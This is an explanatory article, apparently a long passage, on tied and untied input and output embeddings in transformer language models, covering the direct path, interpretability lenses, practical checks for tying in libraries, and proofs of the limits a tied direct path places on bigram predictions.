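# Tied and untied input and output embeddings in transformer interpretability

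## Embedding, unembedding and what it means to tie them

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. The model computes with vectors, so an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector at the start, and an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary at the end. The two matrices have the same number of entries, so a designer can use one set of numbers for both. Models that do this, such as GPT-2, have tied embeddings, while models that train the two matrices separately, such as Pythia, have untied embeddings.

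The difference between tied and untied embeddings matters in interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, because a common method is to multiply an internal vector by the embedding or unembedding matrix and list the tokens with the highest scores. The meaning of this list depends on which matrix produced it and on whether that matrix was trained for both embedding and unembedding or for only one of them.

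### From a token to a prediction

GPT-2, Pythia and most other text generators are decoder-only transformers, in which the prediction at each position depends only on the token there and earlier tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole calculation in the notation used here. V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and d is the width of the model, which is the length of the vectors it works on. In the smallest GPT-2, V is 50,257 and d is 768.

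The embedding matrix W_E is a table with V rows and d columns. Given the token "Barack", the model first looks up that token's row. GPT-2 then adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The result is the first state of the residual stream, the running sum at that position to which every layer adds.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several heads, and only attention moves information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current position and for each earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the residual stream. Two d by d matrices describe a head. The QK circuit, W_Q W_K^T, sets which tokens the head attends to; the OV circuit, W_V W_O, sets what it writes when it attends. The second block is the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by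 one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry and multiplies the result by another matrix. With x for the residual stream, and leaving out the normalisation that modern models apply to the input of each block, a layer computes

x_mid = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Neither block overwrites anything. The row for "Barack" stays in the sum to the end unless some later block adds its negative.

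After the last layer, the model applies a final normalisation to the vector. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, the version in Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has d rows and V columns. This gives V scores called logits, one for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

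### The direct path

The residual stream is a sum, and multiplication by W_U is linear, so the logits split into separate contributions from each attention head, each MLP and the embedding. The final normalisation complicates this a little, because its divisor depends on the whole vector. Researchers usually treat the divisor as a constant for the given input and fold the learned scale into W_U.

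The embedding's own contribution is the direct path. For all tokens at once it is the V by V table

D = W_E W_U

The entry in row a and column b of D is the amount that the embedding of token a adds to the score of b as the next token without passing through any layer. For the smallest GPT-2, D has about 2.5 billion entries. Here vectors are rows and are multiplied by matrices on the right, as in most code. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses column vectors and writes the product as W_U W_E, which is the transpose of D, with the current token along the columns.

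To see what the direct path can do, Elhage and colleagues consider a zero-layer transformer, which embeds a token and unembeds it at once. Such a model has no way to use earlier tokens. The best it can do is learn bigram statistics, that is, how often each token follows each other token, and so the optimal D approximates the bigram log-likelihood. The reason lies in the training loss. Training minimises the average of −log p(b | a) over adjacent pairs of tokens, and for each a that average is lowest when the softmax of row a equals the observed frequencies. This requires

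D_ab = log P(b | a) + c_a

where c_a is any constant for the row. Suppose, with invented counts, that "Obama" follows "Barack" 90 times in a hundred and "Hussein" 5 times. The "Obama" entry in the "Barack" row should then exceed the "Hussein" entry by log(90/5), or about 2.9.

The model can only approximate this table. D is the product of a V by d matrix and a d by V matrix, so its rank cannot exceed d, while the full bigram log-likelihood table could have a rank as high as V. Training a zero-layer model therefore means compressing a 50,257 by 50,257 table through 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note a parallel with Levy and Goldberg's 2014 observation that many early word embeddings amount to factorisations of a log-likelihood matrix.

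A model with layers still contains the term W_E W_U, which depends only on the current token and so can affect only bigram statistics. It no longer has to represent them in full, because attention and MLPs also help predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues describe this direct path in larger models as a kind of residual, which often seems to cover pairs that general rules of grammar do not, such as "Barack" and "Obama". The algebra holds for any transformer, but their account of what the direct path contributes is less certain because the models they analyze have at most two layers and no MLPs.

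A row of W_E encodes which token is present, while a column of W_U encodes what a final vector should look like for that token to come next. So W_U does not undo W_E, despite the name "unembedding", and a good model would have no use for an inverse. If W_U inverted the embedding, D would be the identity matrix and the direct path would predict that every token follows itself, as in "Barack Barack". An exact inverse is also impossible, because the V by V identity has rank V, which D cannot reach. Elhage and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of vectors, on the embeddings and unembeddings together. Some directions served both matrices and others served only one, which would be impossible if the model used a single shared matrix.

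### Tying the two matrices

A model is tied when W_U = W_E^T, so each token's unembedding column is the same as its embedding row. The logit for a token is then the dot product of the normalised final vector with that token's embedding. The direct path becomes W_E W_E^T, a table of dot products between embeddings, which must be symmetric even though bigram statistics are not.

Tying predates transformers. Mnih and Hinton used a shared matrix in a language model in the 2000s, without explaining or testing the choice. Two groups later proposed tying as an improvement, independently and within months of each other. Both worked on recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward.

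Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, argued for tying mainly from experimental results. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 1,500 units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words of English. Tying removed one matrix of 15 million entries, reducing the model from 66 million parameters to 51 million. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Lower is better, and a uniform guess among 75 words has a perplexity of 75. Tying reduced perplexity on the test text from 78.4 to 74.3 but raised it on the training text from 37.8 to 48.5. Together, these changes indicate less overfitting, which Press and Wolf attributed to the smaller number of parameters. For a small model without dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, tying helped on three of four datasets.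 It did slightly worse on the fourth, a set of film reviews, unless they also added a regularised projection before the output.

Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, started from a complaint about the usual set-up. It represents each word once as an input and once as an output with no link between the two, although the inputs and outputs of a language model are the same words and, as they put it, live in identical spaces. They first changed the loss. The usual loss rewards only the correct next word. Theirs also rewards words with embeddings similar to that of the correct word, whose embedding is written here as e:

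soft target = softmax(e W_E^T / τ)

Here τ is a temperature, and raising it flattens the distribution. Inan and colleagues showed that at high temperature, if the model fits this target perfectly, its final vector h satisfies h W_U = e W_E^T for every training example. Given enough varied examples, W_U = A W_E^T for some d by d matrix A. The layers below can apply A instead, so setting W_U = W_E^T from the start loses nothing.

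They checked the derivation on an LSTM with 300 units and a passage of 20,000 words. They measured the distance between the subspaces that the two matrices span, where 0 means identical and 1 means orthogonal. The distance was close to 1 under the ordinary loss and about 0.06 under the new loss alone. The derivation thus justifies tying for a network trained on the new loss, but it does not show that ordinary training would bring the two matrices together, and in this experiment it did not. The case for tying under the ordinary loss rests on measured perplexity. Inan and colleagues agreed with Press and Wolf that tying alone helped, and in large networks it accounted for most of the improvement.

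Both arguments require layers between the two matrices. In the derivation, those layers have to absorb A. Press and Wolf illustrate this requirement with word2vec, an older method of learning word vectors that has an input matrix, an output matrix and nothing in between. If the two are tied, the score for a word appearing next to itself is the squared length of its vector. Words seldom appear next to themselves, so training pushes that score down and shrinks the vector. Tying hurt word2vec in their tests. On one benchmark, the correlation between the model's similarities and human similarity judgements dropped from 0.66 for the untied input vectors to 0.50 for the tied ones. An LSTM avoids this problem because its layers transform the input vector before it reaches the output matrix. A zero-layer transformer also has nothing between the two matrices, so it would have the same problem as word2vec.

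Tying then spread to transformers, including GPT-2 and the text encoder BERT. It saves a larger share of parameters in smaller models, since the vocabulary stays roughly constant while the layers grow. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices of untied Pythia hold 73.4 per cent of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter version and about 9.2 per cent in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Tying would remove half of the parameters in these matrices.

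Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and co-author of the 2021 framework, calls tying "wildly unprincipled and annoying" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. He argues that input and output tokens form spaces with different structures, but grants that tying does not significantly affect performance. Defenders of tying point to the parameters it saves.

### Reading vectors as tokens

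The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the end of the model to a vector from the middle. Let h_ℓ be the residual stream after layer ℓ. The model's real logits are Norm(h_ℓ + everything the later layers add) W_U, and the logit lens leaves out the later additions:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ) W_U

The logit lens is meant to show which next tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped at layer ℓ. Before the first layer, the residual stream holds only the embedding and perhaps a position vector, so the lens gives the direct path's prediction.

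The lens assumes that a middle layer represents information in the same way as the last one. To drop that assumption, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, put a trained affine map in front of it for each layer. With vectors as rows, the tuned lens is

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(h_ℓ A_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The tuned lens is meant to recover the prediction that a layer's state supports, even when that layer encodes it differently from the final layer. The vector b_ℓ approximates what the later layers add on average, and the d by d matrix A_ℓ corrects for the change of representation. Belrose and colleagues freeze the model, including the unembedding W_U that the lens uses, and train only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, starting from the identity map. The training target is the model's own final distribution rather than the true next token, so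 learning facts about text that the model lacks would not lower the training loss.

Both lenses describe a vector in vocabulary space, which means multiplying it by W_E or W_U and listing the tokens that score highest. Researchers describe weights the same way, such as the input or output weights of a single MLP neuron. An input-side reading compares the vector with the rows of W_E to show which token embeddings it resembles. An output-side reading compares it with the columns of W_U to show which predictions it promotes. In a tied model the two readings are the same, apart from how they treat the final normalisation.

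A third option, on the input side, is the effective embedding, which is the token's vector after the first MLP has acted on it. Some analyses use it in place of the token's row in W_E because the first MLP, often called MLP0, changes each token's vector before any later layer receives it.

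## Checking whether a model is tied

Anyone who reads a vector as a list of tokens needs to know whether the model is tied, because the input-side and output-side readings are the same only if it is. The name of a model family doesn't reliably show this, and published lists of which models are tied contain mistakes. A few checks on the model itself are usually enough to find out.

### The checks

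Most open models are available in the format of Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. Each model has a configuration file, config.json, in which tie_word_embeddings can be set to true or false. If the entry is missing, the library fills in a default that depends on the type of model. *Configuration*, the Hugging Face reference for the base class, lists the default as True in version 4.57. For GPT-NeoX, the architecture that Pythia uses, the default is False in EasyDeL, a separate library. Loading the configuration and printing the value is therefore safer than reading the file and guessing the default.

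Some models have two such flags, one at the top level of the configuration and one in a nested block called text_config, where models that take images as well as text often keep their language settings. In Mistral's small model Ministral-3-3B-Instruct-2512, the nested flag was True, but the loading code read only the top-level flag, which was False. According to the commit message on SemanticDiff, a code-review site, the model produced gibberish until a fix made the code check both flags. The training library described in NVIDIA's *tied weights* has a function that finds the flag controlling tying.

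The next place to look is the checkpoint, the file of saved weights. An untied model has to store two V by d matrices. In Pythia these are embed_in and embed_out, and in many newer models the output matrix is named lm_head.weight. If a complete checkpoint has no output matrix, the model is tied, but a model with both matrices in its checkpoint may also be tied, because some files store the same matrix twice.

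Comparing the two matrices in the checkpoint file, before the library loads them, is a useful check. According to DepScope, a site that summarises software releases, newer versions of Transformers tie the weights even when the checkpoint contains both matrices. If someone has set the flag to True by mistake, the library could then discard a separately trained output matrix, and every check on the loaded model would wrongly show it as tied.

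When a loaded model is tied, its input and output embeddings normally share one block of memory. An answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *BERT embeddings for padding token not 0?* traces tying to a single assignment, `output_embeddings.weight = input_embeddings.weight`. If both tensors start at the same memory address, the loaded model is tied. If they don't, it may still be tied, since copying a model or spreading it over several processors can separate the two tensors. In that case, comparing their values settles the question, because two matrices that started from different random values and trained separately would not end up equal in every entry.

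This code runs the checks on a loaded GPT-2:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("openai-community/gpt2")
E = model.get_input_embeddings().weight
U = model.get_output_embeddings().weight

print(model.config.tie_word_embeddings)
print(E.data_ptr() == U.data_ptr())
print(E.shape == U.shape and bool((E == U).all()))
print(E.numel(), sum(p.numel() for p in model.parameters()))
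```

The Transformers library stores the output matrix as the transpose of W_U, with one row per token, so the comparison doesn't require transposing it. For GPT-2, the first three results are True.

The last line checks the parameter count. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million, embedding parameters out of a total of 124 million. A second matrix would bring the total to about 163 million, so the published size fits only a tied model. In *What are tied Embeddings*, Rohanian compared the counts for a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and a width of 2,048. Tying reduced the number of distinct parameters from 1,100,048,384 to 1,034,512,384, a difference of exactly 32,000 × 2,048.

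Published parameter counts are less useful when they are rounded or leave out the embeddings. The release notes for Mistral Large 4, in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), give 49 billion active parameters per token, or 52 billion "including embeddings and output layers". The extra 3 billion would be Vd in a tied model and 2Vd in an untied one, so you can't tell whether the model is tied without knowing the vocabulary size V and the width d.

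### When an analysis library hides tying

TransformerLens is a Python library that gives researchers access to a transformer's weights and internal vectors. Its older loading function, HookedTransformer.from_pretrained, changes the weights by default to make them easier to interpret. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documents three changes that affect W_E or W_U:

- fold_ln multiplies each row of W_U by the matching entry of the final normalisation's learned scale, also called its gain. With g for the gain, W_U becomes diag(g) W_U. The normalisation's bias moves into a bias on the logits.
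- center_writing_weights subtracts from each row of W_E the mean of that row.
- center_unembed subtracts from each row of W_U its mean over all tokens.

None of these changes affects the model's probabilities. Folding only moves a multiplication from one step to the next, LayerNorm would remove the mean of an embedding row anyway, and centring W_U shifts all the logits at a position equally.

These changes, however, make a tied model look untied. For example, if a tied model of width 2 has a token with the embedding (1, 3) and a final gain of (2, 0.5), folding the gain turns the token's unembedding column into (2, 1.5), while centring turns its embedding row into (−1, 1). The library also centres W_U after folding, which changes the column again. A researcher who loads GPT-2 this way and compares W_E with the transpose of W_U will find two different matrices, although the model was trained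 with one. For models with RMSNorm, the documentation advises against the centring that goes with folding, but folding the gain is enough to make the matrices differ.

The processed W_U is still the right matrix for computing logits from a vector that has gone through normalisation without the gain. Applying it after the complete LayerNorm would count the gain twice. For checking whether a model is tied, though, only the raw weights will do. The older interface has a separate function for loading them. In version 3, TransformerLens introduced a new interface, TransformerBridge, which keeps the raw Hugging Face weights unless the user calls enable_compatibility_mode():

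```python
# Older interface: ask for unprocessed weights
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gpt2")

# Version 3: raw weights by default
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
```

The same comparison on GPT-2 can therefore give opposite results under the two interfaces' default settings. An analysis of W_E or W_U is hard to reproduce unless the reader knows which loading call produced the matrices.

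### The status of GPT-Neo

Researchers disagree about whether GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, is tied. Nanda writes in his glossary that GPT-2 ties its matrices and GPT-Neo does not. Lopardo and colleagues use GPT-Neo-2.7B as the tied model in a comparison with Pythia.

Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* supports Lopardo and colleagues. It lists True as the default for tie_word_embeddings and describes the output layer of the text-generating class as a "linear layer with weights tied to the input embeddings". The default configuration is also meant to resemble that of the released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

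It is still possible that EleutherAI trained two separate matrices and the library then tied them, but this is very unlikely. Replacing a trained output matrix with an embedding matrix that had never served that purpose should ruin the predictions, yet people have generated ordinary text with GPT-Neo through this library since Patil added it in *GPT Neo* (2021). The parameter counts also fit a tied model. Pythia-2.8B has the same width and number of layers as GPT-Neo-2.7B. Lopardo and colleagues count 2,775 million parameters in Pythia-2.8B, and 2,646 million if it were tied. GPT-Neo also stores a table of position vectors, which by default has 2,048 × 2,560, or about 5 million, entries. Adding these gives just over 2,650 million parameters for a tied model, which rounds to 2.7 billion, and about 2,780 million for an untied one, which rounds to 2.8 billion.

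GPT-Neo is therefore tied, and the glossary entry is a mistake. Nanda gives no reason for the entry, but he may have confused GPT-Neo with GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's later and larger model, which is untied by default. The processing in TransformerLens, which Nanda created, is a less likely explanation, since it would have made GPT-2 look untied as well.

### Which families are tied

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026), a paper on replacing the input embedding with a fixed encoding of each token's bytes, reports whether several recent models are tied. Together with Lopardo and colleagues and the library sources, it covers many of the models that interpretability researchers use.

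| Model | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Tied | Lopardo and colleagues; Nanda |
| GPT-Neo | Tied | Hugging Face |
| Pythia, all sizes | Untied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| OLMo-1B, February 2024 | Tied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| OLMo-1B-0724, July 2024 | Untied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, all sizes | Untied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| Gemma | Tied | Lopardo and colleagues |
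| Gemma 3 | Tied | Shravan |
| Llama 3 | Untied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2, small models | Tied | Shravan |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | Tied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B and above | Untied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Untied | Lopardo and colleagues; Shravan |
| SmolLM2 | Tied | Shravan |
| Ministral-3-3B-Instruct-2512 | Tied | SemanticDiff |

Most of these entries come from two research papers rather than from the configuration files, so running the checks on the exact checkpoint is still worthwhile. This is especially true for new releases, because developers don't always make the same choice across a model family. Llama 3 and Llama 3.2 differ, and so do two versions of OLMo-1B released five months apart.

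### Pairs of models for comparison

To find out what tying does to a model, researchers need a tied and an untied model that are otherwise alike. Lopardo and colleagues use three pairs to compare the embedding matrices and examine the early layers, but the models in each pair also differ in ways other than tying.

The two OLMo-1B models are the closest match. They have the same core architecture, but the developers trained them separately on different versions of Dolma, a large open collection of text. A difference between the models could come from the data or from chance variation between runs, and one run of each kind is too few to estimate that variation.

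GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B are similar in size and were both trained on the Pile, another open text collection, but they differ in their attention layers and in how they encode position. Every other attention layer in GPT-Neo is local and by default reaches back only 256 tokens. GPT-Neo also adds a position vector to the token embedding. GPT-NeoX, the architecture behind Pythia, rotates part of each head's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. *GPT NeoX 20B* describes applying this rotation to the first 25 per cent of the dimensions. The rotation adds nothing to the residual stream, so before the first layer Pythia's stream contains only the token embedding.

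The layers are also arranged differently. GPT-NeoX by default uses what EasyDeL lists as a parallel residual, in which the attention block and the MLP both read the layer's input:

x_next = x + Attn(x) + MLP(x)

The first MLP in Pythia receives only the current token's embedding. In GPT-Neo, it also receives the position vector and whatever the first attention block has added from other tokens. A difference between the early layers of the two models could easily come from these different inputs rather than from tying.

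The tokenizers, which split text into tokens, differ too. GPT-Neo uses GPT-2's tokenizer and Pythia uses a later one built for GPT-NeoX, so anyone comparing individual tokens has to match them by text rather than row number. Lopardo and colleagues write that the two families share a codebase and training infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's account that EleutherAI built GPT-Neo with Mesh TensorFlow for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Pythia came from the separate GPT-NeoX code, which runs on GPUs.

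Qwen3-4B is tied and Qwen3-8B is untied. They share a tokenizer and a general design, but the 8B model is twice the size. Their embeddings also have different widths, so Lopardo and colleagues can't directly compare a token's vectors across the two models. They compare the token's nearest neighbours in each model instead. They note that the training data is not public and may differ between the models.

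Even if a tied and an untied model have identical layers and are trained on the same data in the same order, the untied model has Vd more parameters, about 103 million at the size of Pythia-1B. Removing that many parameters from the untied model's layers would make the totals equal, but the layers would no longer match.

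## What a tied direct path cannot predict

With e_a for the embedding of token a, the entries of a tied model's direct path, D = W_E W_E^T, are

D_ab = e_a · e_b

Tying restricts in two ways which bigrams the direct path can represent. The table D is symmetric, so D_ab = D_ba for every pair of tokens, and the direct path cannot learn word order. D is also positive semidefinite, so x D x^T is never negative for any row x of V numbers, because it equals the squared length of x W_E. This forces the direct path to favour repeated tokens.

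Nanda mentions the symmetry only as a "fuzzy intuition" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. The proofs below follow from the definitions of tying and the softmax, not from a published paper. They cover only the direct path, and a model's attention and MLP layers can compensate for both limits.

### The symmetry limit

Suppose that the logits are the entries of D plus a bias β_b for each possible next token b. The predicted probability of b after a is then

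Q(b | a) = exp(D_ab + β_b) / Z_a

where Z_a is the softmax denominator, the sum of exp(D_ac + β_c) over all tokens c. Now give each token the weight w_a = Z_a exp(β_a). Multiplying the two lines cancels Z_a:

w_a Q(b | a) = exp(D_ab + β_a + β_b)

Swapping a and b leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so

w_a Q(b | a) = w_b Q(a | b)

Text generated from bigram probabilities is a Markov chain, a process in which the next item depends only on the current one. The last equation is called detailed balance, and a chain that satisfies it is called reversible. Dividing the weights by their total gives π_a, the share of token a in a very long generated text. So π_a Q(b | a) is the frequency of the pair "a b". Detailed balance makes this equal to the frequency of "b a", so a tied model with no layers would generate "Obama Barack" as often as "Barack Obama".

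The bias does not weaken this limit. D_ab + β_b and D_ab + β_a + β_b differ only by a constant in each row, so they give the same predictions, and the second is again symmetric. The bias can account for the overall frequency of each token. Detailed balance gives Q(b | a) / Q(a | b) = π_b / π_a, so if b is 50 times as common as a, it is also 50 times as likely after a as a is after b. The two conditional probabilities can therefore be very different even when the two pair counts are not.

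In Nanda's example, " The" often follows "." but "." does not follow " The". A bias that favours " The" would not solve this, because it would raise the odds of " The" after every token. Full stops are also more common than " The", so a bias based on token frequency would favour the full stop instead. Suppose, with invented counts, that a million tokens contain 40,000 full stops and 5,000 cases of " The", of which 4,000 come directly after a full stop and none directly before one. The true probability of " The" after a full stop is then 0.1. A symmetric table of pair counts that matched this probability and both token counts would also need 4,000 cases of " The" followed by a full stop, so the probability of a full stop after " The" would be 0.8.

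Training would find a compromise. Let N_ab be the number of times b directly follows a, and N_a the number of times a occurs. If D could be any symmetric table, the average loss would be lowest when

Q(b | a) = (N_ab + N_ba) / (2 N_a)

D_ab and D_ba are the same number, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero when the predicted total for both orders equals the observed total. Detailed balance then splits that total equally between the two orders. In the example, the model would predict 2,000 pairs in each order. The probability of " The" after a full stop would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the probability of a full stop after " The" would rise from 0 to 0.4.

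The formula also implies that no observed pair loses more than half its probability, so symmetry alone adds at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the average loss per token compared with perfect bigram predictions. The increase can be larger for a tied model because its table must also be positive semidefinite.

A loop of three tokens provides a test that needs no token counts. In a reversible chain, the probabilities around the loop have the same product in both directions:

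Q(b | a) Q(c | b) Q(a | c) = Q(c | a) Q(b | c) Q(a | b)

Suppose a text uses only the tokens A, B and C. Each token is followed by itself with probability 0.5, by the next token in the cycle A, B, C, A with probability 0.4, and by the previous one with probability 0.1. Multiplying the three probabilities around the cycle gives 0.064 forward and 0.001 backward, so no symmetric table can represent this text, even with a bias. All three tokens are equally common, so there are no frequency differences for a bias to account for.

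The test needs at least three distinct tokens because a text with only two can't break the symmetry limit. After switching from token 0 to token 1, such a text must switch back before it can make the same switch again, so over a long text it switches in each direction almost equally often.

### The repetition limit

For two tokens a and b, compare the probability of repeating each with the probability of switching between them:

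R = Q(a | a) Q(b | b) / [Q(b | a) Q(a | b)]

The denominators Z_a and Z_b and the biases β_a and β_b all appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel. This leaves

log R = D_aa + D_bb − D_ab − D_ba = |e_a|² + |e_b|² − 2 e_a · e_b = |e_a − e_b|²

A squared distance is never negative, so R is at least 1. This means the odds of b against a are at least as high after b as after a. So in a tied model's direct path, each token always counts as evidence that the same token will come next.

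The text "tick tock tick tock" satisfies the symmetry limit, because both orders are equally common, but it breaks the limit on R. "Tock" always follows "tick" and "tick" always follows "tock", so R would have to be zero. The best a tied table can do is give both words the same embedding and predict each with probability one half. The three-token cycle breaks the symmetry limit, but its R for any two tokens is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.1), or 6.25, which is allowed.

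For a vocabulary of two tokens, let p be the probability of switching from 0 to 1 and q the probability of switching from 1 to 0. Then

R = (1 − p)(1 − q) / (pq)

and R ≥ 1 reduces to p + q ≤ 1. A tied direct path can represent a two-token text exactly only if the two switching probabilities add up to no more than 1.

With a larger vocabulary, every pair must pass this check, but that is not sufficient. The full condition applies to the table of log P(b | a), where P is the true probability, after centering it by subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean and adding back the overall mean. Centering removes everything that the softmax denominators and a free per-token bias could supply. A tied direct path can match the bigrams exactly if and only if the centered table is symmetric, positive semidefinite and of rank at most d. An untied model has to meet only the rank condition.

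### Barack and Obama

A tied direct path could not by itself handle "Barack" and "Obama", the example that Elhage and colleagues gave for untied models. These invented probabilities show why:

| Current token | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Barack | Obama | 0.9 |
| Obama | Barack | 0.001 |
| Barack | Barack | 0.0001 |
| Obama | Obama | 0.0001 |

The ratio is

R = (0.0001 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.001) = 1/90,000

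The repetition limit requires a ratio of at least 1, so the ratio from these probabilities is 90,000 times too small. The limit holds for any bias and any model width. To keep the 0.9 and the 0.001, the direct path would have to raise the product of the two repetition probabilities to at least 0.0009, for example by predicting both "Barack Barack" and "Obama Obama" with probability 0.03.

The other option is to make "Obama Barack" even rarer. To keep the 0.9 and both repetition probabilities, the probability of "Barack" after "Obama" could be no higher than about 0.00000001. Detailed balance would then make "Obama" at least 81 million times as common as "Barack", compared with 900 times under the original figures.

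Suppose instead that "Obama" is three times as common as "Barack". For every 1,000 cases of "Barack", the true probabilities give 900 cases of "Barack Obama" and 3 of "Obama Barack". The best symmetric table has 451.5 of each. It gives "Obama" after "Barack" a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.9, and "Barack" after "Obama" a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.001. Even this table breaks the repetition limit unless repeats also become much more likely.

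An untied model has none of these problems. It can give "Obama" an unembedding column u_Obama that has a large dot product with e_Barack, and separately choose a u_Barack that has a small or negative dot product with e_Obama. D can be any matrix of rank at most d. For "tick tock", a width of 1 is enough. With embeddings 1 and −1 and unembeddings −k and k, the table is

| Current token | Logit for "tick" | Logit for "tock" |
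|---|---|---|
| tick | −k | k |
| tock | k | −k |

As k grows, the predictions approach perfect alternation. A tied model can't produce this table at any width, because its diagonal entries would be squared lengths, which can't be negative.

### What the final normalisation changes

The proofs so far leave out the final normalisation, which can weaken both limits. The next table shows what still holds when it is included. With a common divisor, the normalisation divides every token's vector by the same number, as researchers assume when they freeze it. The own-divisor rows describe a model with no layers or position vectors, where the normalisation computes each token's divisor from its embedding alone.

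| Final normalisation | Symmetry limit | Repetition limit |
|---|---|---|
| Common divisor, gain 1 | Holds | Holds |
| Common divisor, RMSNorm with learned gain | Holds | Holds if no gain entry is negative |
| Common divisor, LayerNorm with learned gain | Can fail | Can fail |
| Own divisor, gain 1 | Can fail | Holds |
| Own divisor, learned gain | Can fail | Can fail |

These results come from working through the formulas for LayerNorm and RMSNorm, not from a paper.

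LayerNorm's bias adds a per-token bias β_b to the logits, which both proofs already allow. GPT-2's position vector has the same effect at any given position, as long as the divisor is the same for every input token.

**The divisor.** Dividing by a different number for each input multiplies row a of D by its own scale s_a. This never changes the order of the tokens in a row, but it can make the rows disagree with the columns. For RMSNorm with a gain of 1, the scale is √d / |e_a|, and the logit becomes

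L_ab = √d |e_b| cos θ_ab

where θ_ab is the angle between the two embeddings. If all embeddings have the same length, the table is still symmetric. If their lengths differ, the symmetry limit can fail. With a width of 2 and the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−3, 0), the two products around the loop differ by a factor of about 17.

The repetition limit survives this change. Substituting the new logits gives

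log R = √d (|e_a| + |e_b|)(1 − cos θ_ab)

which is never negative because a cosine can't exceed 1. The same formula holds for LayerNorm with a gain of 1 if each embedding has its own mean subtracted first. So this kind of normalisation can help a tied model represent word order, but it can't help with "tick tock".

In a model with layers, the divisor also depends on what the layers have added, so the scales s_a and s_b can take other values. Suppose embeddings a and b point in the same direction and have lengths 1 and 2, respectively. Then log R = 2 s_b − s_a, so the direct path can break the repetition limit if s_a is more than twice s_b.

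**The gain.** With RMSNorm, a learned gain g and a common divisor of 1, the table becomes W_E diag(g) W_E^T, which is still symmetric, and

log R = Σ_i g_i (e_a,i − e_b,i)²

This stays at or above zero if no gain is negative. Even one negative gain can break the repetition limit, because similarity in that coordinate then lowers the score.

When each token has its own divisor, even a positive gain can break it, because RMSNorm computes the divisor before it applies the gain. A coordinate can therefore increase the divisor but contribute almost nothing to the logits. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 4) with the gain (1, 0.01) give R of about 0.48.

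**Mean subtraction before the gain.** LayerNorm subtracts the mean m_a of an embedding before it multiplies by the gain. The tied unembedding column still contains the original embedding, so the two sides no longer match. With a common divisor of 1, the difference between opposite entries is

L_ab − L_ba = m_b (g · e_a) − m_a (g · e_b)

apart from the bias. This difference is zero if every gain entry is the same. Otherwise it adds an antisymmetric part to the table, but its rank is at most two because it depends on only two numbers per token, m_a and g · e_a. It can also break the repetition limit with a positive gain. For two embeddings that differ by (1, 3) and a gain of (4, 1), log R is −1.

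These loopholes give the model far less freedom than a separate unembedding matrix would. The divisor supplies one number per token and mean subtraction supplies two more, so the model can't choose the order of each pair independently, as it would need to for thousands of names and fixed phrases. The proofs do not show how much of the remaining freedom a trained model uses.

### Training a tied model on two tokens

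A limit on the direct path need not limit the whole model, but it can still affect training. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) studied this by training a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no layer normalisation on sequences of 0s and 1s with fixed switching probabilities p and q. With only two tokens, the symmetry limit has no effect, but the repetition limit does whenever p + q exceeds 1.

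They first proved that, for all p and q strictly between 0 and 1, the tied model has weights that give the chain's true probabilities and so the lowest possible loss. Their construction uses only the current token, with the MLP changing its vector where necessary. So adding one layer is enough in principle to overcome the direct path's limit.

However, training may not find those weights. Makkuva and colleagues proved that if p + q > 1, the tied model also has a bad local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve even though a better setting exists elsewhere. At this minimum, the model predicts 1 with probability p / (p + q), the overall share of 1s in the text, regardless of its input. This is a unigram prediction, one based only on how common each token is.

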